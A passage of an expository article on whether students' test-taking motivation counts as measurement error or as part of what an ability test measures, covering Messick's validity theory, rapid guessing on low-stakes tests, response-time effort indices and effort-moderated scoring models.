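# Test-taking motivation: a source of error in ability scores, or part of what is measured?

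## What the dispute is about

Test-taking motivation is a person's willingness to try on a particular test. It makes almost any test score harder to interpret, because the score depends on both ability and effort during the test. Some measurement theorists treat the influence of effort as error in a measure of ability, some count it as part of what the test measures, and others would report effort separately from ability.

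Suppose a fifteen-year-old knows her algebra and solved simultaneous equations in class last week without help. This morning her school is running a national survey test on its computers. The result will not affect her grade, neither she nor her teacher will see it, and lunch is in twenty minutes. She works through the first few questions properly, then starts clicking through in a few seconds each, and gets 11 of the 30 right.

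Researchers call a test like this low-stakes, because the result has no consequences for the person taking it. They call her clicking rapid guessing, which means answering too quickly to have read and considered the question. Her score of 11 accurately records what she did that morning, but it is badly misleading as evidence that she knows roughly a third of the algebra. The school might also want to know how much of her algebra she will use when nobody makes her, and her clicking could help show that.

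Under an ability-only interpretation, a student's score measures what she can do, excluding motivation, while under an ability-with-motivation interpretation it measures what she does, including motivation. Effort differs slightly from motivation. It is the work and attention a person actually gives to the test, and a motivated student with a fever may manage very little.

### Validity belongs to the interpretation

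A construct is the attribute that a score is interpreted as measuring, such as knowledge of algebra. Constructs cannot be observed directly, so a school infers a student's knowledge from test answers. Psychologists call the quality of that inference validity.

An older definition treated validity as a property of the test. Kelley wrote in 1927 that the problem was "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure", a view that prevailed through the first half of the twentieth century, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. On that definition, someone could validate the algebra test once and then use it anywhere. Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked at the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, rejected this in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He held that validity is a property of the meaning of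 the scores. Scores depend on the questions, the people who answer them and the context in which they answer. The same thirty algebra questions can therefore support a sound conclusion about students in a final examination and an unsound one about students in a survey before lunch.

Messick's view also changed what counts as evidence. Textbooks had listed three kinds of validity: content validity (do the questions cover the subject?), criterion validity (do the scores predict an outcome that matters?) and construct validity. Practitioners tended to treat them as interchangeable and pick whichever was convenient. Messick had already argued in *Validity* (1987) that construct validity is the only type, and that it draws on several kinds of evidence. One is expert approval of the algebra questions. Another is evidence that students go through the mental steps the questions are meant to require,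 which the girl who clicks every few seconds does not do, however good the questions are. Messick mentioned response times as a place to look for this second kind of evidence.

Two things can go wrong with an interpretation in this framework. Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct, as when an algebra test has no word problems. Construct-irrelevant variance is consistent differences between scores that come from something other than the construct. Lucky guesses and slips of the mouse don't count, because they cancel out over a long enough test, whereas a systematic influence does not. Messick thought both threats operate in every assessment, so the practical task is to find out how large they are.

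He divided irrelevant variance into two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty arises when something extraneous makes the task harder for some people. For example, if a test of subject knowledge demands a lot of reading, poor readers and people with limited English get scores that are too low for what they know. Irrelevant easiness arises when something extraneous makes the task easier for some people, so their scores are too high. The format of a question may give away the answer, or a music student may be asked to sight-read a piece she has already practiced.

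Low motivation most resembles irrelevant difficulty, since it makes some people score lower than their knowledge would allow. But Messick traced irrelevant difficulty to features of the task, and the algebra questions were no harder for the girl who clicked through them than for the boy beside her who kept working. Her score was lower because of how she responded to a test that did not count. Messick's framework can still cover this case, because it includes persons and context among the contributors to scores. However, his definition of irrelevant difficulty does not by itself classify motivation as irrelevant, so that classification needs a separate argument.

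### The same variance can change status

Messick gave two examples in which a source of variance is contamination under one interpretation of a score and legitimate under another. Advocates of either reading of the algebra score can draw on them.

In a test of subject knowledge, heavy reading demands are irrelevant difficulty. But suppose the test is used only to predict a criterion, which is an outcome outside the test, such as job performance. If doing well on the criterion requires reading as well as subject knowledge, the part of the score that comes from reading helps the prediction, and Messick was willing to call both sources of variance valid for that purpose. He added that the reading demands become irrelevant difficulty again as soon as anyone interprets the same score as a measure of subject knowledge.

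The other example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which looks like irrelevant variance in a test of mathematical knowledge. But the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the American association that published standards for school mathematics in 1989, set out a broader aim, "mathematical power", which includes communication. A test of mathematical power that left communication out would underrepresent the construct.

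Motivation could be a legitimate part of a score either because it helps predict an outcome or because it belongs to the construct being measured, and the two cases require different arguments. A college that wants to predict first-year grades might keep the variance due to motivation because grades depend partly on attending class and finishing problem sets. It would need data to support this, since willingness to try on a survey test may have little to do with willingness to finish coursework. A school system might instead define its construct as the mathematics that students use without being pushed. Prediction then matters less, but the system has to defend its definition and show that a test given on one morning is a fair sample of that construct.

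Messick offered no rule for deciding which sources of variance belong to a construct. He called the boundary of construct-irrelevant variance "a tricky and contentious issue", and he thought it depended on how compelling the case was for counting a source of variance as part of the construct rather than as a rival explanation of the scores. When he described how test developers set the limits of a construct, he listed motives among the attributes that an assessment may be meant to reveal, alongside knowledge, skills and attitudes. This allows for motivation in general to be part of a construct, but it is weak support for including test-taking motivation in a construct called "knowledge of algebra", because the list covers assessments of every sort, including tests of achievement motivation, which are meant to measure motives.

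Messick also pointed out that the name of a construct carries values. Calling it "algebra ability" or "mathematical engagement" can lead people to judge and treat the girl with 11 out of 30 differently. Suppose her school puts her in a remedial class. Under an ability-only interpretation, this is a measurement problem, because her score was too low for a reason unrelated to algebra and the harm comes from an invalid inference. Under an ability-with-motivation interpretation, the score may describe her correctly, and whether a remedial class is the right response to a student who does not try is a question of policy. Messick wanted testers to keep these two sources of harm apart, which they can do only after deciding what the score is supposed to mean.

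### Competence, performance, and a person's best

Psychologists have older terms for the gap between what the girl knows and what she did. Linguists following Noam Chomsky separated linguistic competence from linguistic performance, and Messick drew a similar contrast for school learning. His *The Psychology of Educational Measurement* (1984) describes how to assess competence "as moderated in performance by personal and environmental influences". *Evaluating assessment quality in competence-based education* (Baartman, Bastiaens and colleagues, 2007) paraphrases his view as being that competence is what a person knows and can do under ideal circumstances, while performance is what the person actually does under existing circumstances. Messick recommended measuring the relevant circumstances too, so that a reader of the score could take them into account.

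Stevenson-Hicks and Dillon (1983), in *Competence vs. Performance and recent approaches to cognitive assessment*, attributed disparities between competence and performance to motivational and personality factors as well as the demands of the task and the situation. They thought that traditional ways of giving tests were less sensitive to people's cognitive abilities than they could be.

In 1975, Messick illustrated a practical consequence with a dictated spelling test. If a child gets the words wrong, it is valid to report that the child failed to spell them. Reporting that the child is unable to spell them needs more support, because inattention, deafness or lack of motivation would produce the same errors. Similarly, the algebra score shows that the student got 11 questions right, but concluding that she can do about a third of the material requires ruling out the clicking as an explanation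 for her score.

Messick did not go as far as the ability-only interpretation, which treats competence as the real target and performance as a flawed view of it, though this point might seem to favour it. In *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (1992), he distinguished assessing a performance for its own sake from using it to assess competence. He repeated the distinction in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity* (1994), where he wrote that performance more often serves to assess knowledge or skill, though sometimes its own quality is the issue. For example, judges at a piano competition mark the playing they hear, while a conservatory listening to the same pianist may want to know what she could become.

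The word "competence" also has no fixed meaning. Baartman and colleagues, writing about vocational and professional education, found that most definitions combine knowledge, skills and attitudes. An educator who uses the word in that sense counts something close to motivation as part of competence, while a reader of Messick's 1984 work would not.

The American psychologist Lee Cronbach drew a related distinction between tests of maximum performance and tests of typical performance. In a test of maximum performance, such as an intelligence test or a test of job knowledge, the tester wants to find out how well people do when they try as hard as possible, and encourages them to do so. Alfred Binet, who developed the first widely used intelligence test, had followed this principle decades earlier. He wanted examiners to encourage or admonish each child, depending on which brought out the child's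 best. Typical performance is what a person ordinarily does when not pressed, and testers usually measure it with questionnaires about personality, interests or attitudes. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes Cronbach as saying that a test of typical performance investigates "not what the person can do but what he does". Psychologists often shorten the contrast to "can do" and "will do".

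In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli extended the distinction between maximum and typical performance from tests to work. As Klehe and Latham describe their account, maximum performance occurs when people know they are being evaluated, have been told to try hard, and work for a short enough period to stay focused. Typical performance occurs when people are unaware of any evaluation, have no such instructions, and work over an extended period. Nearly everyone tries hard under the maximum conditions, so the remaining differences between people should mainly reflect ability. Sackett and his colleagues regarded the two kinds of performance as ends of a continuum.

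Klehe and Latham tested part of this on 167 students in a Canadian MBA programme. Classmates rated each student's teamwork on the same behavioural scale, once for ordinary conditions and once for a five-day period that called for maximum performance. Ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance. The study supports the distinction but provides no evidence about effort on a test, because the motivation measures came from interviews with 79 of the students about their past decisions and future intentions in team situations.

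The survey test is a poor sample of both maximum and typical performance. It was designed to measure maximum performance, with right answers and a score that rises with knowledge, but the girl sat it without the pressure that normally produces maximum performance. Unlike a worker under observation, who has to try or risk trouble with a manager, she could choose whether to try. The test also lasted less than an hour one morning, she knew it was a test, and she may behave quite differently in a physics lesson where the algebra is useful to her. Her score of 11 is well below her best and could also be below her ordinary standard. A defender of the ability-with-motivation interpretation has to address that possibility as well as the objection that motivation is not ability.

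### Why reliability cannot settle it

An invented example makes the disagreement exact. Suppose that every student's score is a simple sum:

score = ability + motivation + error

Error stands for luck and slips, and it is unrelated to the other two parts. Variance is the usual measure of how much people differ (the average squared distance from the mean). Across all the students, let it be 70 for ability, 10 for motivation and 10 for error. Let abler students also try a little harder, with a covariance of 5 between ability and motivation; covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The variance of a sum counts each covariance twice, so the variance of the scores is

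70 + 10 + 10 + (2 × 5) = 100.

A covariance of 5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 here, which is a modest assumption. Klehe and Latham found a correlation of 0.44 between their ability and motivation factors, though with very different measures.

How well does the score track each construct? The squared correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. For the ability-only interpretation, the covariance of the score with ability is ability's own variance plus its covariance with motivation, or 70 + 5 = 75. The squared correlation is

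75² ÷ (100 × 70) = 0.80.

For the ability-with-motivation interpretation, the construct is the sum of ability and motivation, with a variance of 70 + 10 + 10 = 90. Its covariance with the score is also 90, because the only other ingredient of the score is unrelated error. The squared correlation is

90² ÷ (100 × 90) = 0.90.

The score fits the broader construct better because the definition now includes more of what already contributed to the score, so the better fit is not evidence in favour of that construct. Adding reading speed or familiarity with computers to the definition would improve the fit in the same way, if those contributed to the score.

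One student might be 8 points above average in ability and 4 points below average in motivation, while another is 4 points above average in ability and average in motivation. Leaving luck aside, both score 4 points above average. The tie is a mistake under the ability-only interpretation, since the first student has more ability, but correct under the ability-with-motivation interpretation.

Reliability is the statistic that testers most often report about a test, but it does not show which student's advocate is right. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) defines it as the degree to which scores are stable and consistent, and adds that reliable scores may still lack validity. Classical test theory, the standard statistical model, splits a score into a true part and an error part, and reliability is the true part's share of the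 variance. A person's "true score" is the average that the person would get over endless repetitions of the test, whatever produces that average. If the girl clicks every time, the effect of her clicking is included in her true score. With steady motivation, the true variance in the example is 90 and the reliability is 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90. The calculation does not depend on what the test is meant to measure, so the reliability is the same under both interpretations.

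Reliability can even fall when scores become a better measure of ability. Suppose the school gets every student to try equally hard. The variance in scores then comes only from ability and error, and totals 80.

| | Students try as much as they like | All students try equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 100 | 80 |
| Reliability | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| Squared correlation with ability | 0.80 | 0.875 |
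| Squared correlation with ability plus usual motivation | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The scores now measure ability better but are slightly less reliable. A tester who wanted to measure only ability, but judged the change by reliability alone, would reject an improvement. If the scores are meant to reflect both ability and motivation, the same change makes them worse, because the test no longer measures an important part of the construct. In Messick's terms, the school has removed construct-irrelevant variance under the first interpretation and introduced construct underrepresentation under the second.

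The sum is a simplification because it lets a student gain points from motivation alone. In reality, effort mostly brings out knowledge the student already has, and a student who has never seen an equation gains little by concentrating. A more realistic model would change the figures, but reliability still couldn't be used to distinguish one repeatable influence from another.

Testers can estimate reliability from the agreement between questions within one sitting or from the agreement between two sittings. Suppose that a student's motivation, apart from the small part linked to ability, depends on mood and changes completely between sittings. Agreement within one sitting would still give a reliability of about 0.90, because the mood affects all the questions that day, while scores from two separate days would correlate at about 0.80. The gap helps show how lasting the motivation is. It doesn't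 show whether motivation belongs to the construct, since reading skill is very stable and can still be contamination, while anxiety changes from day to day and is still what an anxiety test measures.

A tester needs evidence other than the score to learn how much of a low score reflects a lack of effort. Neuropsychologists routinely collect such evidence, using tools such as performance validity tests. The Institute of Medicine describes these as short measures that clinicians place among the ordinary cognitive tests to judge whether the person is trying hard enough for the results to reflect ability.

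## The case for treating low motivation as error

Educational testers share the neuropsychologists' worry, and many who study low-stakes tests respond to it the same way. They hold that when a student scores low because she isn't trying, the test has mismeasured her ability, and someone should correct the score or at least warn the people who will use it.

Teachers and officials use algebra test scores to judge how much algebra students know. But how hard students try changes with the stakes of the test, even when their knowledge doesn't. Students who try less usually score lower than their knowledge would allow. This lowers some people's and groups' scores more than others', which also distorts comparisons between them. If all of this is true, low motivation is a source of construct-irrelevant variance.

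In 2004, the American testing specialists Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing counted motivation among the sources of such variance. In *Low examinee effort in low-stakes assessment*, Wise and DeMars (2005) reviewed earlier research and concluded that low motivation is associated with substantially lower performance. In *Effort analysis*, Wise (2015) described the damage as a "person-specific, systematic negative bias". Adding the same few points to everybody's score would not correct this bias, because it differs from person to person. A longer test would not remove a systematic bias either, and may even make it worse. In *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values*, Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026) analysed a German reading test in which rapid guesses rose from 0.2% of answers on the first multiple-choice question to about 5% on the last few.

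*The Impact of External Events on Low Stakes Assessment* (2024) illustrates irrelevant variance with a mathematics test in a hot classroom. The heat lowers scores, nobody thinks heat tolerance is part of mathematics, and testing in a cooler room gives better information about what students know. The comparison only partly fits low motivation, because trying is something the student does rather than a condition imposed on her, and a teacher might reasonably want to know about it. Advocates of the ability-only interpretation can accept this and still argue that a mathematics score should not reflect how hard she tried.

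### Effort changes while knowledge stays the same

Researchers can check this claim by giving the same people a test that counts and one that doesn't on the same day. In *Effort in Low-Stakes Assessments*, people who had just taken the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, volunteered to take another verbal or quantitative test purely for research. The less time they spent on it, the further their scores fell below the ones that counted. The drop virtually disappeared among the more than 80% of the sample who used at least a third of the time allowed.

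These volunteers were probably more motivated than fifteen-year-olds whose school enters them for a survey. The volunteers were also not assigned to hurry, so tiredness may have made them both spend less time on the test and score lower. Still, they are very unlikely to have forgotten much between one test and the next.

DeMars (2007), in *Changes in rapid-guessing behavior over a series of assessments*, found a similar pattern without any change in the stakes. Students took a series of tests in two sessions, in the first and fourth weeks, and the order varied, so some took a given test early and others took it late. Those who took it late guessed rapidly more often and scored lower. It seems unlikely that students lost that much knowledge in three weeks.

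Effort also varies more between test-takers as the stakes fall. According to *Test Taking Effort and Remote Test Administration* (2023), students tend to try hard enough to show their ability on a high-stakes test, but only some work hard on a low-stakes one. Differences in scores on a high-stakes intelligence test, like differences in maximum performance at work, should mainly reflect ability, but *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* calls it naive to assume that people try equally hard when the result doesn't matter.

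### How much a guess costs, and whom

Giving up on a question and guessing lowers a student's expected score only if the student would have done better than chance by trying. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a student with an 80% chance of working out the answer loses 55 percentage points by guessing, and a student with a 40% chance loses 15. A student with a misconception, who would be right less than a quarter of the time after thinking about the question, gains by guessing, so the bias that Wise described is only a tendency.

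The same amount of guessing therefore lowers abler students' scores more. If two students who would get 80% and 40% with full effort both guess on a quarter of the questions, their expected scores are 66% and 36%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30, though both tried equally hard.

Welling and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation, which let them set the true abilities. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people taking a test of 20 four-option questions, and repeated this 1,000 times under each of 12 combinations of conditions. In the worst combination, the groups truly differed by one standard deviation, rapid guesses made up 15% of answers, and the more able group guessed more. Ordinary scoring estimated the gap at 0.85 standard deviations. When rapid guesses made up only 5% of answers and the true gap was half a standard deviation, the average error never exceeded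 0.04.

Low motivation distorts averages as well as gaps. Rios, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Impact of Careless Responding on Aggregated-Scores*, found that careless answers lowered a group's average by about 0.20 standard deviations once they exceeded 6.25% of all answers on an easy test, or 12.5% on a moderately difficult or difficult one. Students lose the most by guessing on easy questions.

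Differences in effort between men and women can distort published comparisons of their scores. *The Role of Gender in Test-Taking Motivation under Low-Stakes Conditions* (DeMars, Bashkov and Socha, 2013) reviewed studies of whether students turned up for an assigned test, how long they spent on each question and how much effort they reported. Women generally tried harder. The difference was mostly at the very bottom of the range, where lack of effort harms scores most, because men were more likely to make almost no effort. (The algebra example, in which the girl clicks through and the boy works, reverses the usual pattern.) Conscientious and agreeable students tended to try harder, while those who preferred to avoid work tended to try less. DeMars, Bashkov and Socha thought that sex differences in these traits might explain part of the gap.

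PISA, the international survey that tests fifteen-year-olds in many countries, has no consequences for the students who sit it. As Welling and colleagues report, Anaya and Zamarro found in 2023 that boys guessed rapidly more often than girls in PISA, regardless of ability. Adjusting for this moved the gap in boys' favour by up to 36% of a standard deviation in mathematics and up to 40% in science, depending on the method. Even half of such a shift could change what a government concludes about how well its schools teach girls and boys. Under an ability-with-motivation interpretation, however, the unadjusted gap is the right one, and the adjustment hides a real difference in motivation between boys and girls.

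### The assumption that a score is about knowledge

The argument assumes that the score measures knowledge, which is already the ability-only interpretation. Someone who reads the score as a record of what students do can agree that effort varies with the stakes and between the sexes, but deny that any of this variation is error. Against that person, the argument would be circular. Appealing to what most users believe would also be weak, because if officials misread a score, a tester can relabel it without changing the number.

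Wise avoids the circular reasoning by making his case conditional. He writes that whenever a test is used to infer a student's achievement level, users need to trust that the score reflects what the student knows and can do. Anyone using a score for that purpose must therefore address the student's effort. But someone using it for another purpose, such as finding out how much algebra students will do unprompted, does not have to accept that effort contaminates the score.

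Many uses meet Wise's condition. American universities often test students when they arrive and again after a programme, and treat the difference as learning. Schaefer and Finney (2025), in *The Influence of Student Disengagement on a Non-Cognitive Measure*, point out that low effort biases these gains. If students try hard in their first week and are bored with testing two years later, the university can appear to have taught them nothing. It is hard to think of a use for a number that mixes learning with boredom. *Examinee Noneffort and the Validity of Program Assessment Results* (2010) covers three common designs for judging programmes, and in each one a modest amount of rapid guessing strongly affected the results.

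The usual way of computing scores also supports treating low motivation as error. Many large testing programmes use item response theory, which models the probability of a correct answer from a person's ability and the question's features. In the standard models, that probability rises with ability on every question. This is reasonable when students read the questions, but it doesn't hold for a student who clicks through them and may get hard questions right early on and then miss easy ones. A programme that reports ability estimates from such a model therefore assumes that students tried.

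Professional guidance also starts from how scores are interpreted. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, most recently in 2014. As Schaefer and Finney summarise it, testers should support their proposed interpretations with evidence, which can come from the test's content, the response processes, the internal structure of the answers, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Effort fits most naturally under response processes, the mental steps that Messick wanted testers to check. Like Messick's framework, the *Standards* do not by themselves make motivation irrelevant to what a test measures.

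Motivation has not been prominent in recent work on the *Standards*. NCME's *Testing Standards* lists five areas of change in the 2014 edition, including accountability, accessibility and technology, but not motivation. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announces the committee in charge of a revision now under way. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues asked for suggestions in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, and the requests they highlight concern technology-based testing, artificial intelligence, fairness and newer statistical models, not test-taking motivation.

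### Anxiety and coaching

Critics reply that a test with consequences is no purer a measure of ability than one without. Raising the stakes makes most people try, but it also makes some of them anxious and leads others to get coaching. Gaye-Valentine and Crede (2013), in *Assessing the construct validity of test anxiety*, found that anxiety made scores on a measure of academic aptitude worse at predicting outcomes. A writer in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that a Cambridge University review of primary education had blamed high-stakes school tests for a rise in anxiety. Coaching can raise a score by more than it raises knowledge, as with the piece that Messick's music student had already practised. The same stakes also affect people differently. *A theoretical model of stakes and their impact* (2026) proposes that the effect of a test depends on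 the value people attach to its consequences.

An advocate of the ability-only interpretation can accept all of this, because anxiety and coaching produce irrelevant variance for the same reason low motivation does. Haladyna and Downing were writing about high-stakes tests. The reply is a stronger objection to the idea that a high-stakes score reveals true ability and that the gap between it and a lower score measures lost effort. If a student gets 70% with nothing at stake and 80% in the final examination, she may have tried harder in the examination, or she may have had tutoring between the two tests.

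The GRE comparison gives some evidence that real consequences did not upset some people much more than others. Among those who used at least a third of their time on the research test, scores on the two tests correlated almost as highly as their reliability allowed. If anxiety had affected these people very unevenly, the correlation should have been lower. The study could not detect coaching, since a coached person would have benefited on both tests.

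Testers who want to avoid this trade can leave the stakes low and correct the scores afterwards.

### Measuring effort with a clock

To correct a score, a tester has to know when the student was trying. Asking her afterwards is cheap, but she may not answer accurately. A computer can also record how long she spent on each question. The tester sets a time threshold and treats any faster answer as a rapid guess. Response-time effort, an index that Wise and his colleague Kong described in 2005, is the share of questions that the student answered at or above the threshold:

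response-time effort = questions answered at or above the threshold ÷ all questions

A student who guesses rapidly on 10 of 40 questions has a response-time effort of 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Researchers commonly count a student as engaged if the figure is above 0.90.

Choosing the threshold takes some judgement. The simplest rule uses the same limit for every question, such as five seconds, whether the question is a one-line sum or about a long passage. Another rule sets the limit at a fixed share, perhaps 20%, of the average time that students spend on the question. Or the tester can plot the response times, look for a small hump from the guessers and a large one from everyone else, and put the threshold in the dip between them, though some questions have no visible dip. In the German reading test, where average times ran from 18 to 36 seconds a question, Welling and colleagues chose thresholds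 between 5 and 10 seconds by eye.

### Dropping students and dropping answers

Motivation filtering removes every student whose effort falls below a cut-off and computes the results from the rest. It is easy to carry out and works with any measure of effort, including a questionnaire. But it suits averages better than decisions about individuals, because the students it removes get no score. In the algebra example, the school would learn only that the girl's 11 out of 30 is unusable and that she needs another test. That is worth knowing before anyone puts her in a remedial class, and Wise argued that measurement professionals have a responsibility to point out such invalid scores to the people who rely on them.

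Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, introduced a finer tool. Effort-moderated scoring keeps the student and discounts only her rapid guesses. The model for a single question is

P(correct) = S[c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))] + (1 − S)g

P(correct) is the probability that the student answers the question correctly. S is her effort on that question, 1 for a considered answer and 0 for a rapid guess. θ (theta) is her ability, on a scale where the average is usually 0 and the standard deviation 1, and b is the difficulty of the question on the same scale. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. c is the chance that a student of very low ability gets the question right after considering it, and g is the chance that a rapid guess is right, usually one divided by the number of options. The exponential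 function, exp, gives the curve its S shape.

For a considered answer, the last term is zero, which leaves a standard model for multiple-choice tests. For a rapid guess, the bracket drops out and only g remains. Since g does not depend on ability, a rapid guess gives the scorer no information about ability, whether it is right or wrong. The scorer can therefore treat the question as unanswered.

Suppose a student takes a test of 40 questions with four options each. She considers 30 of them and gets 24 right, then guesses rapidly on the other 10 and can expect to get 2.5 of those right. Ordinary scoring gives her 26.5 out of 40, or 66%, compared with 80% on the questions she considered. If every question has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.2, a success rate of 80% corresponds to an ability of 1.10, and 66% to an ability of 0.32. Scoring only the questions she considered therefore raises her ability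 estimate by more than three quarters of a standard deviation.

Using 30 answers instead of 40 makes the result somewhat less precise. The standard error of an 80% success rate (the typical size of its chance error) rises from 6.3 to 7.3 percentage points.

Wise and DeMars tried the model on real and simulated answers that included rapid guesses. It fitted the answers better than the standard model, estimated the properties of the questions more accurately, and produced ability estimates that agreed better with other measures. *Modeling student test-taking motivation in the context of an adaptive achievement test* (2016) extends the evidence to an adaptive test, where each question depends on the student's earlier answers. Among the accounts of unmotivated behaviour it compared, only the effort-moderated model was consistent with how students guessed. When DeMars rescored her two sessions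 with the model, the difference between the first and fourth weeks shrank. It shrank further when she dropped everyone who had guessed rapidly on 5 or more of the 30 questions.

This is better read as evidence that rapid guesses and considered answers come from different processes. It doesn't prove that motivation lies outside the construct. A defender of the ability-with-motivation interpretation could accept that the processes differ and still object to discarding the guesses, because they show which students stopped trying.

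### What the corrections take for granted

Filtering gives a fair average only if the students who remain are about as able as those who are removed. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* cites early work in which response-time effort showed discriminant validity against SAT scores, meaning that it did not simply measure the same thing as the American college admissions test. But Welling and colleagues, summarising more recent studies, report that abler people typically guess less. Expectancy-value models, which many researchers use to explain low effort, offer a plausible reason for this link. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* describes these models, in which motivation for a task depends partly on whether a person expects to succeed, so a student who expects to fail has less reason to try.

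A link of this kind can make filtering less accurate than leaving the scores alone. In an invented year group, 60 students would get 80% with full effort and 40 would get 50%, so the true average is 68%. If ten of the stronger students and 20 of the weaker ones guess on a quarter of the questions, the uncorrected average is 65.4%. Removing the 30 guessers leaves 50 strong students and 20 weak ones, whose average is 71.4%, which is further from the true figure. Discounting only the rapid guesses would keep all 100 students and give 68%, as long as the guessed questions were no harder than the rest. Rios and colleagues found that dropping unmotivated people inflated the average by as much as 0.42 standard deviations when carelessness was related to ability. That is about twice the error they found when 6.25% or 12.5% of answers were careless.

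The guessed questions may well have been harder, because difficult questions tend to attract more rapid guesses. If the student with 40 questions would have got only 4 of the last 10 right by trying, her score with full effort would have been 28 out of 40, or 70%, which is much closer to the raw 66% than to the corrected 80%. Effort-moderated scoring deals with part of this problem, because its model includes the difficulty of each question, and success on 30 easy questions counts for less than success on 30 hard ones. But it cannot account for questions that are hard for her in particular. If she clicks past every question on quadratic equations because she never learned the topic, the scorer discards the answers that would have shown this gap in her knowledge.

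A response-time threshold also misses slow inattention. If a student looks out of the window for a minute and then picks an option at random, she has passed the threshold and the model counts her answer as considered. If 5 of the 30 considered answers were slow guesses of this kind, she would get 1.25 of them right on average, leaving 22.75 right out of the 25 she worked on. Her success rate when trying would be 91%, so the corrected 80% would still be too low. The model also cannot represent half-hearted work, because S takes only the values 0 and 1.

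Some fast answers, however, may reflect knowledge. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* states the assumption that a rapid guess succeeds at or near the chance level, regardless of the person's achievement. In the German reading test, people got 32% to 34% of the flagged answers right, depending on the threshold, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. Welling and colleagues regard the excess as slight. It could be luck, since few answers were flagged, or it could mean that some quick readers knew the answers and the correction discarded their responses.

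### How the methods compare

Recent studies favour discounting rapid guesses over adjusting for each person's effort, at least when the aim is to compare groups. Large surveys such as PISA draw several plausible values of each person's ability, rather than computing a single score, using both the answers and background information such as sex. An easy way to allow for effort is to add each person's response-time effort to the background information and leave the answers unchanged. Welling and colleagues tested this in their simulation and found that it hardly helped, because the rapid guesses were still among the answers and pulled the estimates down. In the worst combination of conditions, where the true gap was 1.00, ordinary scoring and the adjustment both gave 0.85.

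Discounting the guesses themselves gave 0.97 with a fixed five-second threshold and 1.03 with thresholds fitted to each question. Adding the background adjustment gave 0.97 and 1.02, so the choice of threshold mattered more than whether the tester made that adjustment. The simulation suited these methods because Welling and her co-authors generated the data from two separate processes, quick guessing and honest work, much as effort-moderated scoring assumes. It included no students who made only a partial effort or whose attention wandered.

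Correcting for rapid guesses made less difference in their real data. Among 478 current and former university students, about 3% of answers were rapid guesses. The reading gap between two groups of subjects was 0.66 standard deviations with ordinary scoring and between 0.59 and 0.64 with the six corrected versions, with wide and overlapping margins of error. A tester can skip the correction without much harm, but only after checking that rapid guesses are this rare.

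Alahmadi and DeMars (2024), in *Comparing examinee-based and response-based motivation filtering methods in remote low-stakes testing*, used data from tests that students took remotely in spring 2021. They scored the data six ways, removing either students who had finished too quickly overall or individual rapid answers, with stricter and looser thresholds. They compared the results with those of earlier students who had taken the tests in person, and favoured filtering, whichever method was used. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 students had studied through a pandemic and may actually have known less.

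*Enhancing Effort-Moderated Item Response Theory Models by Evaluating a Two-Step Estimation Method* proposes three variants of the effort-moderated model, some of which estimate ability and guessing together.

Schaefer and Finney's practical difficulty was deciding which students to drop. They looked for three signs of disengagement among 3,169 first-year students at an American university, who had taken a knowledge test and then an 11-statement questionnaire about their attitudes to communication. They flagged students who guessed rapidly on more than 10% of the knowledge test, students who reported low effort for the whole session, and students who gave the same answer to every statement in the questionnaire, even though two were worded negatively. Altogether they flagged 745 students, or 23.5%.

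The three signs identified rather different students. Of the 745 students, 468 showed only one sign and 32 showed all three. Of the 141 who gave the same answer throughout, 90 (64%) had also guessed rapidly. (The paper reports 41% because it leaves out the 32 students with all three signs.) About half of those who reported low effort had guessed rapidly. A university that used only one sign would have missed at least a third of the students whom the three together identified.

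Schaefer and Finney then checked whether filtering brought the questionnaire closer to its intended structure, in which the statements measure willingness to communicate and confidence in doing so. In the full data, answers to the two negative statements were related more closely than these traits could explain, with a leftover correlation of 0.21. Removing the students who gave the same answer throughout, only 4.4% of the sample, reduced it to 0.10, and removing all 745 reduced it to 0.03. They concluded that any of the methods improves the fit, but the result for filtering by self-reported effort was mixed, because two of the three fit indices improved slightly and the third worsened from 0.886 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is best. The study is evidence that inattentive people distort the pattern of responses, but the questionnaire has no right answers, so a test of knowledge would need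 its own check that filtering brings scores closer to what students know.

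## The case for counting motivation as part of what is measured

Correcting a score for rapid guessing removes evidence about which students stopped trying. Some psychologists and education officials want to keep that evidence in the score, because they care about what people do with their knowledge as well as how much they know.

### Competence as successful behaviour

In *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973), the American psychologist David McClelland attacked the intelligence and aptitude tests that schools and employers used to select people. He thought the tests predicted school grades because schools set similar tasks, and that they had little proven connection with success elsewhere. Applicants to the Boston police, for example, had to take a three-hour intelligence test that included words such as "pyromaniac" and "lexicon". McClelland wanted testers to follow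 police officers around, list what they do and test applicants on a sample of it. He called this criterion sampling. His simplest example was the driving test, in which people are assessed while driving.

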